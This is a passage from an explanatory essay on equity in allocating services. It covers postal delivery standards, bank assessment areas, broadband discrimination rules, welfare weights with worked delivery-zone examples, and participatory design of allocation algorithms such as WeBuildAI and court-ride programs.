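The Postal Service had counted pieces of mail instead and concluded that "a majority of the impacts will be for urban communities". The Postal Regulatory Commission objected that this method gives little weight to places that send little mail.

The two counts agree more than the argument suggests. By the Postal Service's figures, rural areas sent 15 percent of all single letters and 25 percent of those facing a slower standard, and 39.3 percent of all single letters would slow down. So roughly 65 percent of rural letters and 35 percent of others would be slowed, which is very close to the regulator's figures. Most of the slowed letters would come from cities because most letters do, but a minimum service guarantee applies to each place, so the relevant measure is how likely a letter from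 that place is to be slowed.

The Postal Service lost $9.5 billion in 2024 and expected the changes to save $3.6 billion to $3.7 billion a year, about 4.4 percent of its operating expenses. The regulator thought that the estimate was too optimistic and that the plan appeared inconsistent with the duty to serve all areas. It had too little information to decide whether the plan also broke a separate ban on unreasonable discrimination among mail users. In its *Response of the United States Postal Service to the Advisory Opinion* (2025), the Postal Service accused the regulator of prejudging the plan and ignoring its benefits.

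The Postal Service went ahead with the changes anyway. GAO's *Mail is Taking Longer to Deliver* reports that the Postal Service has missed most of its First-Class targets since 2022, even though it had lowered its standards, and that rural residents may be the most affected by the changes.

The changes slowed mail, especially far from the hubs, but did not end delivery to anyone. The statute still required service to every community but set no numerical standard for speed, so the postal service could slow delivery to cut costs. A minimum service guarantee protects only what it specifies, so a legislature that cares how long rural mail takes would have to set a maximum number of days.

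### Who draws a bank's territory

The Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law against redlining, sets a looser minimum. Regulators rate how well each bank meets the credit needs of its communities, including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, and consider that record when the bank applies to merge or open a branch, but the law doesn't require a bank to make any particular loan.

The ratings would mean little if a bank could limit its territory to the customers it preferred. Banking Dive describes a bank's assessment area as the territory served by its branches, ATMs and offices. Under rules from 1995, the bank draws this area itself, but it must use whole census tracts and include the tracts around its branches where it makes a substantial share of its loans. It may leave out part of a county that it can't reasonably serve, but the boundaries may not reflect illegal discrimination or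 arbitrarily exclude low- or moderate-income tracts.

These limits work well for catching a gap in the middle of a service map, like the one Amazon left in Boston. They are much weaker where a bank has stayed away from a whole part of the city, because the area is based on the bank's existing branches and loans. A bank could also defend a boundary next to a poor neighborhood as practical rather than arbitrary.

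In 2023 federal regulators adopted a rule that would have reduced this discretion by making large banks include whole counties. A federal court in Texas blocked it in March 2024, before it took effect, so the 1995 rules still apply.

Two of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a new version on July 31, 2026. According to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026), the proposal would leave the assessment-area framework largely unchanged. It would do more to change how thoroughly regulators examine each bank. A bank with at least $1.649 billion in assets now counts as large and faces separate tests of its lending, services and investments. The proposal would raise that threshold to more than $10 billion.

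According to Covington's *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026), 376 large banks would move to a lighter category, and about 80 percent of the banks the OCC and FDIC supervise under the act would face only a lending test. Fewer banks would have to take the service test, which is the most relevant test to a neighborhood without a branch because it considers where a bank puts its branches. Banks still classed as large would continue to take it. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, so the banks it supervises would stay under the 1995 rules.

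### Equal broadband, if providers can afford it

Congress came closer to guaranteeing a minimum internet service in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. Under the act, people within a provider's service area should have equal access to broadband, meaning the chance to subscribe to service of comparable speed and quality on comparable terms, as far as this is technically and economically feasible. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write rules to achieve this, including by preventing discrimination based on income, race, ethnicity, color, religion or national origin.

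The FCC voted three to two in November 2023 to adopt a rule prohibiting practices that gave these groups different access to broadband, even unintentionally, unless "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility" justified them. The provider had to prove the justification.

That defense was narrower than the one in housing law, where a defendant can point to any substantial, legitimate interest. Nathan Simington, one of the dissenting commissioners, argued that it would force providers to sacrifice profits. The six-zone firm would lose money in E and F but still make a profit overall. It has no defense for leaving out E and F if feasibility means that the business as a whole can afford the service, but it may leave out both if each zone has to pay for itself.

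Nobody settled that question, because the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule on May 6, 2026. The court held that "discrimination" "based on" a characteristic ordinarily implies intent, and that the act lacks language about results, such as the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable." It also held that the FCC had overreached by covering companies other than broadband providers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026) explains that the FCC must still write a rule, but the ruling limits it to intentional discrimination. In July, Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules Poised for a Narrower Rewrite* (2026) reported that panelists at a legal webinar expected a much narrower version.

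A narrower rule may accomplish very little, because when the FCC adopted the broader rule, it had found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination kept people from getting broadband. The FCC never enforced the broader rule against anyone, according to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*, so there is no record of what it would have done.

Congress could avoid the dispute about intent by requiring each provider to offer a stated speed to every address in its service area. A household without that speed would then need to prove only its address and its speed. The provider would still decide where its service area ended, so the law would also need to limit that choice, as it does for a bank's assessment area.

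### When a firm would rather leave

After the court's decision, the FCC said the 2023 rule would have made it harder for internet providers to finish closing the digital divide. Critics of service floors argue more generally that a firm that has to serve everyone may build less or leave.

In the original six-zone example, the firm's threat to leave isn't very convincing. Serving every zone would still be profitable, so the firm would leave only if its money could earn more elsewhere.

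Suppose each order is worth $3.40 instead of $3.90. The firm would gain $200 a day in A and $90 in B, break even in C, and lose $430 in D, E and F. Without a service requirement, it would serve A and B. Serving every zone would lose $140 a day, so a firm required to serve all or none would serve none. The 20,000 residents of A and B would lose their deliveries without any benefit to residents of E or F.

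The city could relax the floor to require delivery within two days instead of one. The firm could then visit E every second day with 500 orders instead of every day with 250. Assuming the earlier cost formula applies to the number of orders on each run, the cost per order in E would fall from $4.00 to $3.00, so E would make money even at $3.40. F would break even. The Postal Service saved money in much the same way when it combined its trips. In both cases, people in places that are expensive to serve wait longer. Some of them would also stop ordering because they want same-day delivery.

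Cross-subsidy keeps the higher floor by using money from profitable customers to cover losses on others. At $3.40, the firm would need about 7 cents more on each of its 2,100 daily orders to break even, assuming nobody ordered less.

Competition can undo this arrangement. With the extra charge, each order in A would bring in about $3.47 and cost $3.00 to deliver. A rival that served only A could charge 20 cents less and still profit. If it took all of A's customers, the original firm would lose the roughly $233 a day that had been paying for deliveries elsewhere. Cross-subsidy therefore works best when every competitor has to meet the same floor, or when the law protects the firm from competition, as the Postal Service's monopoly on letters does. Even a monopoly can't stop customers from switching to email. The Postal Service's regulated mail volume fell from 151.9 billion pieces in 2014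 to 105.5 billion in 2024, leaving less revenue to support a network that must still reach everyone.

Public payment puts the cost on taxpayers instead. How much the city would have to pay depends on whether it also imposes the floor. A firm free to choose its zones makes $290 a day in A and B, so the city would have to cover the full $430 loss in D, E and F to persuade it to serve everyone. If the firm's license required it to serve all or none, $140 a day would be enough to break even, because its gains in A and B would cover the rest. It would probably want somewhat more to stay. The floor and the payment therefore work better together than alone, because the floor puts the profits from A and B toward the expensive zones and the payment keeps the firm from leaving.

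Congress took this approach to broadband. The Eighth Circuit notes that the 2021 act provided $42.45 billion in grants, mostly for planning and building networks, and $14.2 billion to help low-income households pay their bills. Companies that receive the building grants must use the money "in an equitable and non-discriminatory manner". This condition comes from the statute and the grant contracts, so it did not depend on the rule the court struck down.

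## The case for stating whose benefit counts for how much

Welfare weights let a planner compare one person's benefit with another's above the minimum, which a service floor does not. A welfare weight is a number for how much a unit of benefit to one person counts relative to the same benefit to another. Supporters argue that designers who add up benefits choose weights even if they never discuss them, because adding without weights gives everyone a weight of one. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) applies this argument to software that maximizes average accuracy, since doing so in effect involves a decision about how to distribute value.

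### The weights in the delivery firm's objective

For each zone z, let n_z be the daily orders, c_z the cost per order and w_z the welfare weight. A weighted version of the six-zone firm's objective is to maximize

Σ n_z × (w_z × $3.90 − c_z), summed over the zones served.

The firm's actual objective sets every w_z to 1, so a delivery counts for what the customer pays, whoever the customer is.

Serving a zone raises the weighted total if w_z is more than c_z / $3.90, which is about 1.026 for E and 1.077 for F. Weights of 1.03 on E and 1.08 on F, with 1 everywhere else, would therefore lead the firm to serve both zones. Its cash earnings would fall from $995 to $910, but its weighted total would rise from $995 to about $1,002. Because the weights are stated, a manager who thinks 1.03 is too generous to E can object to it and give a reason.

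Counting every dollar equally can also give some people much more weight than others. Liscow's transport example values an air traveler's hour at $63 and a bus rider's at $25, so a planner who wanted to count their hours equally would have to weight the bus rider's dollars about 2.5 times as heavily as the air traveler's.

### Deriving weights from income

Economists usually base the weights on income, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, gives this formula:

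weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust the incomes for household size and makeup, since the same income goes further for one person than for a family of four.

The power, 1.3, is an estimate of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's income rises by 1 percent. If it were zero, an extra dollar would be worth the same to everyone and every weight would be 1. At a power of 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and at 1.3 it is worth 2.46 times as much. HM Treasury bases its figure on a review of international evidence.

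Suppose the national median income is $60,000, and the medians in E and F are $45,000 and $40,000. The weights are (60 ÷ 45)^1.3 = 1.45 for E and (60 ÷ 40)^1.3 = 1.69 for F, far more than is needed to bring in either zone. A median income 2 percent below the national median would be enough for E, and 6 percent below for F.

But the same formula gives an absurd result for a rich zone. If A's median income is $90,000, its weight is 0.59, so a $3.90 delivery there counts as $2.30. That is less than the $3.00 it costs, and the firm would drop its most profitable zone. The mistake is to treat the $3.90 as the customer's benefit, when it is money the customer hands over to the firm. A better objective applies the weight only to what customers gain beyond the price, and counts the firm's profit or loss separately:

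Σ n_z × [w_z × (v_z − $3.90) + ($3.90 − c_z)]

Here v_z is the most that an average customer in the zone would pay for a delivery. Zone A now stays in whatever its weight, because its customers and the firm both gain. The firm loses 10 cents on each order in E, so E is included if its customers value a delivery at about 7 cents more than they pay (7 × 1.45 is about 10). The threshold for F is about 18 cents. Without weights, the thresholds would be 10 cents for E and 30 cents for F. If the firm's owners are richer than the median, their losses should also count for less, which would lower both thresholds further.

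### How much priority the worst off should get

The income formula accounts only for how much more a poor person gains from a dollar. A utilitarian needs no other weight, because utilitarianism adds up well-being regardless of who has it. A prioritarian adds a further weight, because they think a given improvement in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Under maximin, the planner chooses whatever is best for the worst-off group, and gains to anyone else can't outweigh even a small loss to that group. The planner who minimized the longest trip to a clinic was applying maximin to distance.

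Suppose a city can afford one of two bus improvements, each serving the same number of people. One is worth $260 a year to each rider, and its riders have the median income of $60,000. The other is worth $100 a year to each rider, and its riders have half that income.

| Approach | Weight on the poorer group | Weighted benefit, poorer against richer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | $100 against $260 | Richer group |
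| Utilitarian, power of 1.3 | 2.46 | $246 against $260 | Richer group |
| Prioritarian, with an extra factor of 1.5 | 3.69 | $369 against $260 | Poorer group |
| Maximin | Overriding | Not compared | Poorer group |

Under maximin, the city would choose the poorer group even if its improvement were worth only $1 a rider. Few people would accept that for bus routes, though many would find it more reasonable for basic needs. Evidence about income can help set the utilitarian weight, but the extra factor of 1.5 is a moral judgment that no study can establish.

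### Working backward from a past decision

An outsider can also start from an existing allocation and infer the weights that would justify it. The delivery firm's map puts only loose limits on those weights. Leaving out E implies a weight of at most 1.03 there, which is consistent with counting everyone equally but also with giving E's residents no weight at all. Leaving out D would be more informative. Serving D is worthwhile when everyone counts equally, so leaving it out would imply a weight below 0.97, unless the firm had made a mistake.

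We can learn much more from a ranking of thousands of households. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) studies PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Families had to send their children to school or take them to the doctor regularly, and nearly all complied. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as family structure, occupation and housing.

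The score alone can't show why a group ranks high. Officials may have favored the group, or its members may simply benefit more from the money. The researchers separated these explanations in three steps:

1. *Estimate what each household would gain.* The government had chosen at random which villages would join first, with 320 starting in 1998 and 186 waiting until 2000. Comparing them gave estimates of how the program affected consumption, young children's sick days and missed school days for different kinds of household.
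2. *Write down the value of helping each household.* This is w × (b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school + a). The welfare weight w depends on income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household's head. The b terms are the values placed on each outcome, and a is the value of giving the money whatever its measured effects.
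3. *Find the weights that best explain the ranking.* A statistical model searches for the values that make the actual order of 7,767 households most likely.

The method needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much officials care about that household. Otherwise, favoritism alone could explain any ranking. The researchers used characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household.

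Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the program implicitly gave indigenous households about 17 percent less weight than other households, even though it ranked them much higher than otherwise similar ones. Indigenous households ranked higher because they gained more from the program, and they would have ranked higher still if it had weighted everyone equally. The sign of this difference is fragile, because indigenous households had the higher weight when the researchers measured consumption gains in pesos instead of proportionally. Even by that measure, the difference in weight was much smaller than one would infer from the ranking alone.

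The ranking also implied extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households. Health and schooling accounted for less than 1 percent of the program's implied value, although policy documents emphasized both. The estimates for those outcomes are imprecise, however. The researchers also calculated that officials would have put richer households first if they had cared only about school attendance.

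Implied weights do not prove motives, because officials may have misjudged who would benefit. The weights also depend on which characteristics the analyst includes. If officials are racially biased and the analyst leaves race out, the bias may show up as a preference for some income level that correlates with race. Costs would also complicate an audit of a delivery map. Each PROGRESA household cost almost the same to help, whereas the auditor would have to compare one customer who is expensive to serve with several who are cheap to serve.

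### Rides to court

A program that offers free rides to court faces the delivery firm's problem with higher stakes. People who miss a court date in the United States may be arrested and jailed, and some miss it because they have no way to get there. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, considered how a public defender's office might allocate rides on a limited budget. An obvious method is to rank clients by

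(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) ÷ cost of the ride.

This method gets the most people to court for the money, but it favors people who live near the courthouse because their rides are cheaper. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. The researchers applied the method to the office's case records, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone offered a ride would appear in court. With a budget of $80,000, the office would, without anyone intending it, spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

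Their alternative is to maximize

average value of the outcomes − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|,

without exceeding the budget. The first part can include welfare weights. For example, an office could give extra weight to clients who often encounter the police, since a missed date is more likely to land them in jail. The second part puts a price, λ, on unequal spending. In the main simulation λ was 0.004, so a $1 gap for one group counted as much as four missed court dates per 1,000 clients.

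The absolute value (the vertical bars) would normally rule out linear programming, a fast and standard optimization method. The researchers replace each gap with a new variable that must be at least as large as the gap in either direction. A larger value lowers the total, so the software makes the variable as small as it can, which is the size of the gap. A problem with 1,000 types of client then takes a second or two to solve.

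A new program won't know whom rides help most, so the researchers simulated methods that update their estimates after each client and solve the problem again. Two of these methods got better results during the trial than assigning rides at random throughout, and also learned better policies for later use. One of the two estimates uncertain options optimistically. With no penalty for unequal spending, it spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average for everyone. With the penalty, the shortfall was $2.21. A modest penalty narrows a gap but doesn't close it, because beyond some point closing it further would sacrifice too many appearances.

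To see what trade-off people might choose, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 136 Americans about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents lived farther from court. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances overall so that Black clients got more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but people within each party disagreed widely. The poll is small, and deciding whom to ask and how to combine their answers is a separate problem.

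*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) quantifies a similar choice in a fictional city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents due in court. The plan that maximized appearances got 730 more people to court and gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides got 710 more people to court, so with an even split, 20 more people miss court and risk arrest. Some people would accept that and others would not, but neither group would see the tradeoff if a rule simply required equal shares.

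American agencies often can't lawfully use race in this way. They could instead penalize spending gaps between neighborhoods in the objective, although choosing neighborhoods because of their racial makeup carries the legal risks described earlier.

### Official weights in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's formula for weighting benefits by income is optional. Analysts who use it must also show the unweighted figures, so that decision makers can see what difference the weights make. If a proposal aims to redistribute, or would have highly significant distributional effects, analysts should estimate how it affects the welfare of different groups.

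In *Distribution Incidence Research*, a study for Britain's Department for Transport, Batley (2026) finds the case for weights persuasive but sees serious practical barriers to applying the formula. Only a handful of British transport models separate travelers by income, and the income data is too coarse for the models. It is also hard to tell who finally benefits. If a faster train line raises rents, for instance, part of the passengers' gain goes to their landlords, who may be much richer.

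The department has considered a shortcut: assigning weights by type of transport, purpose of trip and distance. This makes a bus trip a proxy for a low income. Batley objects that incomes vary widely among people making the same kind of trip, so the shortcut would hide the differences the weights are meant to capture. The study's preferred method is to weight by income directly, although that would require new models. The study also reports that governments worldwide rarely use distributional weights in official work, and never in transport.

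The US government officially encouraged agencies to use distributional weights for only 14 months. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees regulation, instructs agencies on cost-benefit analysis through a document called Circular A-4. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a November 2023 revision included recommendations on distributional weighting. The government rescinded that version in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

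### Whether the numbers are arbitrary or too exact

Critics can fairly ask why the power should be 1.3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. It uses 1.0 to compare benefits to people today with those to future people, who will probably be richer. That comparison also depends on how much less a pound is worth to a richer person, so using 1.0 there and 1.3 for distributional weights is awkward.

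The choice of power can change a decision. In the bus example, a utilitarian would favor the richer group at a power of 1.3 but the poorer group at 1.5. The preference switches at about 1.38, and an analyst can report that figure rather than claim to know the right power. The choice hardly matters for zone E, where at any of the three powers customers need to value a delivery at only 6.5 to 7.5 cents more than they pay.

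Leaving the weights out gives everyone a weight of 1, which is also a choice, and the evidence that an extra dollar matters more to the poor counts against it. The more serious worry about stating weights is that officials will adjust them until their favorite project wins. Setting the formula before anyone knows which projects it favors, and also publishing the unweighted results, as HM Treasury requires, would make this harder.

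Weights based on averages are more open to the charge of false precision. A weight of 1.45 for zone E would also apply to a rich household there, and nobody knows the right weight to two decimal places. But the delivery firm doesn't need an exact figure. In the simple version of its objective, it needs to know only whether E's weight should be above 1.03. In the better version, the largest uncertainty is how much customers in E value a delivery, which the firm would have to estimate even if it used no weights.

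### Claims that people refuse to trade

Some people object to assigning weights at all because any finite weight can be outweighed. If enough people in A to D gain a little, a weighted total can justify leaving F without an ambulance. Many people think a claim to emergency care, or to equal treatment by a public agency, shouldn't depend on how much others would gain from ignoring it.

Being open about the weights doesn't answer this objection. The FHA published its racial rules, and a "Reject" for location worked much like a weight of zero on the applicant's benefit. Publishing the rules made the policy easier to attack, but it was still just as wrong. Explicit weights are therefore safer when combined with limits that rule out some plans, such as a ban on racial discrimination or a minimum level of service.

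Economists can reply that a floor also contains a hidden weight. Requiring delivery in F at $4.20 an order implies a weight of at least 1.08 in the simple version of the objective. If the cost rose to $39, the implied weight would be at least 10. Someone who would drop the requirement at that price was already trading delivery in F against money, and would do better to state the weight. But if they would keep it at any price the city could pay, they have a different kind of commitment, which a constraint expresses more accurately than a very large weight. Most people would probably drop the requirement well before $39 for same-day parcels, but many would not for ambulances.

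## The case for asking the people affected before the system is built

A service floor or a welfare weight helps only if somebody thinks to include it. The delivery firm's analysts could have added either one in an afternoon, but nobody had asked who lives in zone E. Designers can't list values they don't notice, so some critics want the people who will live with a system to help specify it while its objective and data can still change.

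*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) argues that the people who define problems for machine learning usually do so informally and by intuition, and may know too little about the lives of those most at risk. It recommends that they work with policymakers and vulnerable groups to develop an explicit account of causes, including delayed effects and feedback loops. In the delivery example, residents of zone D could have told the analysts that they had stopped ordering because the firm kept turning them away.

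### How "better leads" became a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one company as it turned a business goal into a modeling problem. One of the two worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected applications from people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold them to car dealers as leads. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then changed shape several times:

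1. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and settled on whether a dealer could finance the applicant.
2. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the task became matching each applicant with the dealer most likely to say yes.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they had too little data for matching.
4. CarCorp had rough credit scores for about 10 percent of its leads. Staff hoped to predict scores for the rest and use them in place of dealers' decisions.
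5. The scores came in ranges that overlapped, such as 376–425 and 401–450. Business analysts suggested a shortcut. Market research indicated that applicants above 500 had a much better chance of approval, so the model would only have to sort people into two groups, above 500 and below.

Under the matching version, an applicant with a score of 480 would go to whichever dealer seemed most likely to accept, so almost everyone had some chance of a loan. Under the cutoff of 500, that applicant might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. The cutoff solved a problem with untidy data. Staff never explicitly debated its ethics, and nobody at CarCorp decided that people below it should go without loans.

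Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. Matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cutoff might have led dealers to consider people they used to ignore. CarCorp halted the project because its best model was only slightly better than a coin flip, so no applicant lost a loan. This is a single case, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects there.

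Smaller choices can also move benefits or burdens from one group to another. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research on tax audits in which the people selected changed a great deal when a model predicted the amount of misreported tax instead of only whether it exceeded some threshold. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 percent chance of owing an extra $2,000, and another has a 20 percent chance of owing an extra $50,000. A model that predicts whether someone owes more than $1,000 ranks the first taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts the amount owed ranks the second higher, because the expected amounts are $1,800 for the first and $10,000 for the second.

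These examples support asking early but also suggest that asking once isn't enough. People at a public meeting at the start of the CarCorp project would have discussed "lead quality", which hardly anyone would oppose. The decision that mattered came later, when an analyst proposed the number 500.

### The check that transit agencies had to make

American transit agencies have had to examine who gains and loses before they change their service. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. To enforce it, the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which distributes federal transit funds, required larger agencies to carry out an equity analysis in four steps:

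1. *Define a major change.* Each agency writes its own definition. According to FTA's *Title VI QA* (2012), the public must take part in developing it and the agency's board must approve it. The sample definition in FTA's *Title VI Service Equity* (2012) includes any new route, any eliminated route, a cut of more than 20 percent of a route's miles, and a cut of at least 25 percent in daily service hours. Agencies must analyze every fare change, however small.
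2. *Set the thresholds.* The agency decides how large a gap counts as a disparate impact on minority riders, and how large a gap counts as a "disproportionate burden" on low-income riders.
3. *Compare who is affected.* The agency maps the change against census data on residents or uses data on its riders. It then compares the people affected with the population or ridership as a whole.
4. *Respond to a gap.* Under an earlier version of the rules, agencies had to avoid or mitigate disproportionate harm, as PRRAC's *White Paper on FTA Title VI Circular* (2010) explains. Under the 2012 version, an agency could go ahead despite a disparate impact if it had a substantial legitimate reason and no less harmful alternative would meet its goals.

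This procedure would easily have caught the disparity in the six-zone plan. Launching a service counts as a major change under the FTA's sample definition. Black residents are 38 percent of the city but 15 percent of the people who would gain the service, a gap of 23 percentage points. Someone would have had to present that figure to the board before service began.

The result is less dependable when the gap is smaller, because each transit agency sets its own test for disparate impact. OCTA, the transit agency for Orange County, California, finds a disparate impact only if a fare increase is more than 10 percent greater for minority riders. CTPS, the transportation planning staff for the Boston region, notes that the Federal Transit Administration lets agencies choose between ridership and population data.

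That choice can decide the outcome. Suppose an agency plans to cancel a bus route and treats a gap of more than 10 points as a disparate impact.

| | Along the route | Whole system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share of residents | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Minority share of riders | 67% | 55% | 12 points |

The agency passes if it uses population data but fails if it uses ridership data. Requiring it to choose its data before it proposes the cut would prevent it from picking whichever dataset lets it pass.

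Under the sample definition, an agency could also cut a route's daily hours by 24 percent without doing any analysis. Adegoke (2026), in *How Your City Can Pass Its Federal Transit Equity Test*, objects that a system can look fair only because it has pushed everyone else into cars. The analysis compares groups, so a city that made every route equally bad would pass it, and riders there would need a guaranteed minimum level of service.

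In 2009, Public Advocates, a California civil rights group, complained to the federal government about a rail link that BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, planned to build to Oakland's airport. The group's *Trump Transit Secretary Rescinds Key Civil Rights Law Once Used on BART* (2026) calls the case a landmark. By the group's account, the Federal Transit Administration found that BART had not done the required analysis and withdrew federal money from the project. BART built the link anyway, and it opened in 2014. The case shows that an agency could lose federal money for skipping the analysis, but it doesn't show that doing the analysis would have changed the route or the fare.

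### What the June 2026 rule left standing

The Transportation Department removed the legal basis for most of this on June 11, 2026, without first asking for public comment. Its Title VI regulations now prohibit only intentional discrimination, according to the Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (2026). The department deleted the general ban on criteria that have a discriminatory effect and the references to effects in its rules on where agencies put facilities. It says it will take no action under Title VI based on disparate impact.

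The steps of the equity analysis are in a separate FTA circular, which the rule did not rewrite and FTA does not appear to have revised. But the department expects agencies to submit shorter reports without disparate impact or disproportionate burden policies. Public Advocates' *Preserving Disparate Impact for Transit* points out that the circular's requirements were based on the deleted regulations. An agency that skipped the analysis today would therefore face little risk of federal enforcement.

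Riders couldn't enforce the rules themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue under disparate impact regulations of this kind. That left enforcement to federal agencies. A complaint like the one against BART can now proceed only if it alleges intent. Protection for low-income riders had already weakened when FTA withdrew its environmental justice circular in September 2025, after the executive order behind it was revoked (Federal Register, 2025).

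Some of the old system survives. Agencies must still have racial and ethnic data available on who benefits from their programs, and the department and private plaintiffs can use such data as evidence of intentional discrimination. California has a similar state law. Elsewhere, agencies can keep their own policies. For example, *Service and Fare Change Equity Policy* (2023), approved by the board of the MBTA, Boston's transit agency, calls for an equity analysis before any major service change or fare change takes effect. The Office of Congresswoman Lateefah Simon has urged states and local agencies to continue these analyses voluntarily, though agencies whose managers would rather not know the results are the least likely to do so.

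The department's legal argument resembles the one against the effects test in lending, but the department also objects to the investigation itself. It says an agency risks liability for disparities "which the recipient may not even know about without investigation", and so has to pay for impact studies and think about race. Supporters of equity analysis would agree with that description and say the analysis should be required because agencies may not otherwise know about the disparities.

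Neither side has much evidence about the compliance burden. FTA estimates that the 100 larger agencies each spend 45 hours a year on their entire Title VI reports, but it has no separate figure for the equity analyses. The department opened about 330 Title VI complaints from 2021 to 2025 and did not track how many involved disparate impact. The department's worry that liability pushes agencies toward racial balancing is more serious. But a duty to publish who gains and who loses, with no penalty for the result, would create much less of that pressure. The alternative the department discussed and rejected was liability in a narrower set of cases.

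### Letting 23 models vote on where the food goes

In an equity analysis, officials check a plan they have already drawn up. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people outside the organization help write the objective. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They tended to pick organizations they remembered from recent use, so 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations, though nobody had planned this.

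Over a year, three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors took part. (One of the volunteers was really a couple.) The researchers followed these steps:

1. *Choose the factors.* From earlier interviews, they selected travel time, the recipient's size, its clients' income, poverty and access to food, the time since its last donation, its recent total, and the type of food.
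2. *Compare pairs.* Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the donation. From these answers, software estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. *Write a rule.* Fifteen participants also assigned points to each factor themselves.
4. *Pick a model.* These participants saw both versions of their priorities and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model learned from their answers, and five chose their own rule. For the eight who left early, the researchers used the learned model.
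5. *Vote.* For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. If there are m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points. This is the Borda rule.
6. *Leave the decision to a person.* A dispatcher sees the 12 recipients with the most points, and how each group of participants ranked them, and then decides.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. A staff member's model therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and a recipient organization's model had three.

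The researchers then reran 1,760 past donations, assuming that each went to the models' first choice.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index; 0 is perfectly equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
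| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

*WeBuildAI* (2019) reports a simulation in which food went to more organizations and to poorer neighborhoods, and the drives got shorter. The simulation included only some of the practical limits dispatchers face, so part of the improvement might disappear in daily use.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random would have brought the index down to 32, so it was easy to distribute food more equally than the dispatchers had. Staff gave heavy weight to the time since a recipient's last donation, and that factor alone tends to spread food around. A formula written by the three staff members might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not report testing one. The organization already knew that its donations were skewed and wanted to fix this, so participation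 did not uncover the problem.

Participation revealed that staff members disagreed about whether to favor large or mid-sized organizations and how much poverty should count. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member suspected that the office had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

Consultation might reveal something similar for the delivery firm. The software considered only daily service, because that was what the analysts had in mind. Residents of E might say they would accept a delivery every second day, the same change that made E profitable under the relaxed service floor. No change to the weights would have produced this plan, because it wasn't among the options.

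### Who gets invited

The firm would hear that suggestion only if it asked people in E. A survey of its customers would reach only people in A to D, who may be quite satisfied.

The food project had a version of this problem. 412 Food Rescue recruited participants outside its own staff by emailing its contact list, and everyone who took part was white except one Asian person. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for these clients, for privacy reasons, and that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them. The researchers planned to recruit more minority participants and look for ways to include clients in later work.

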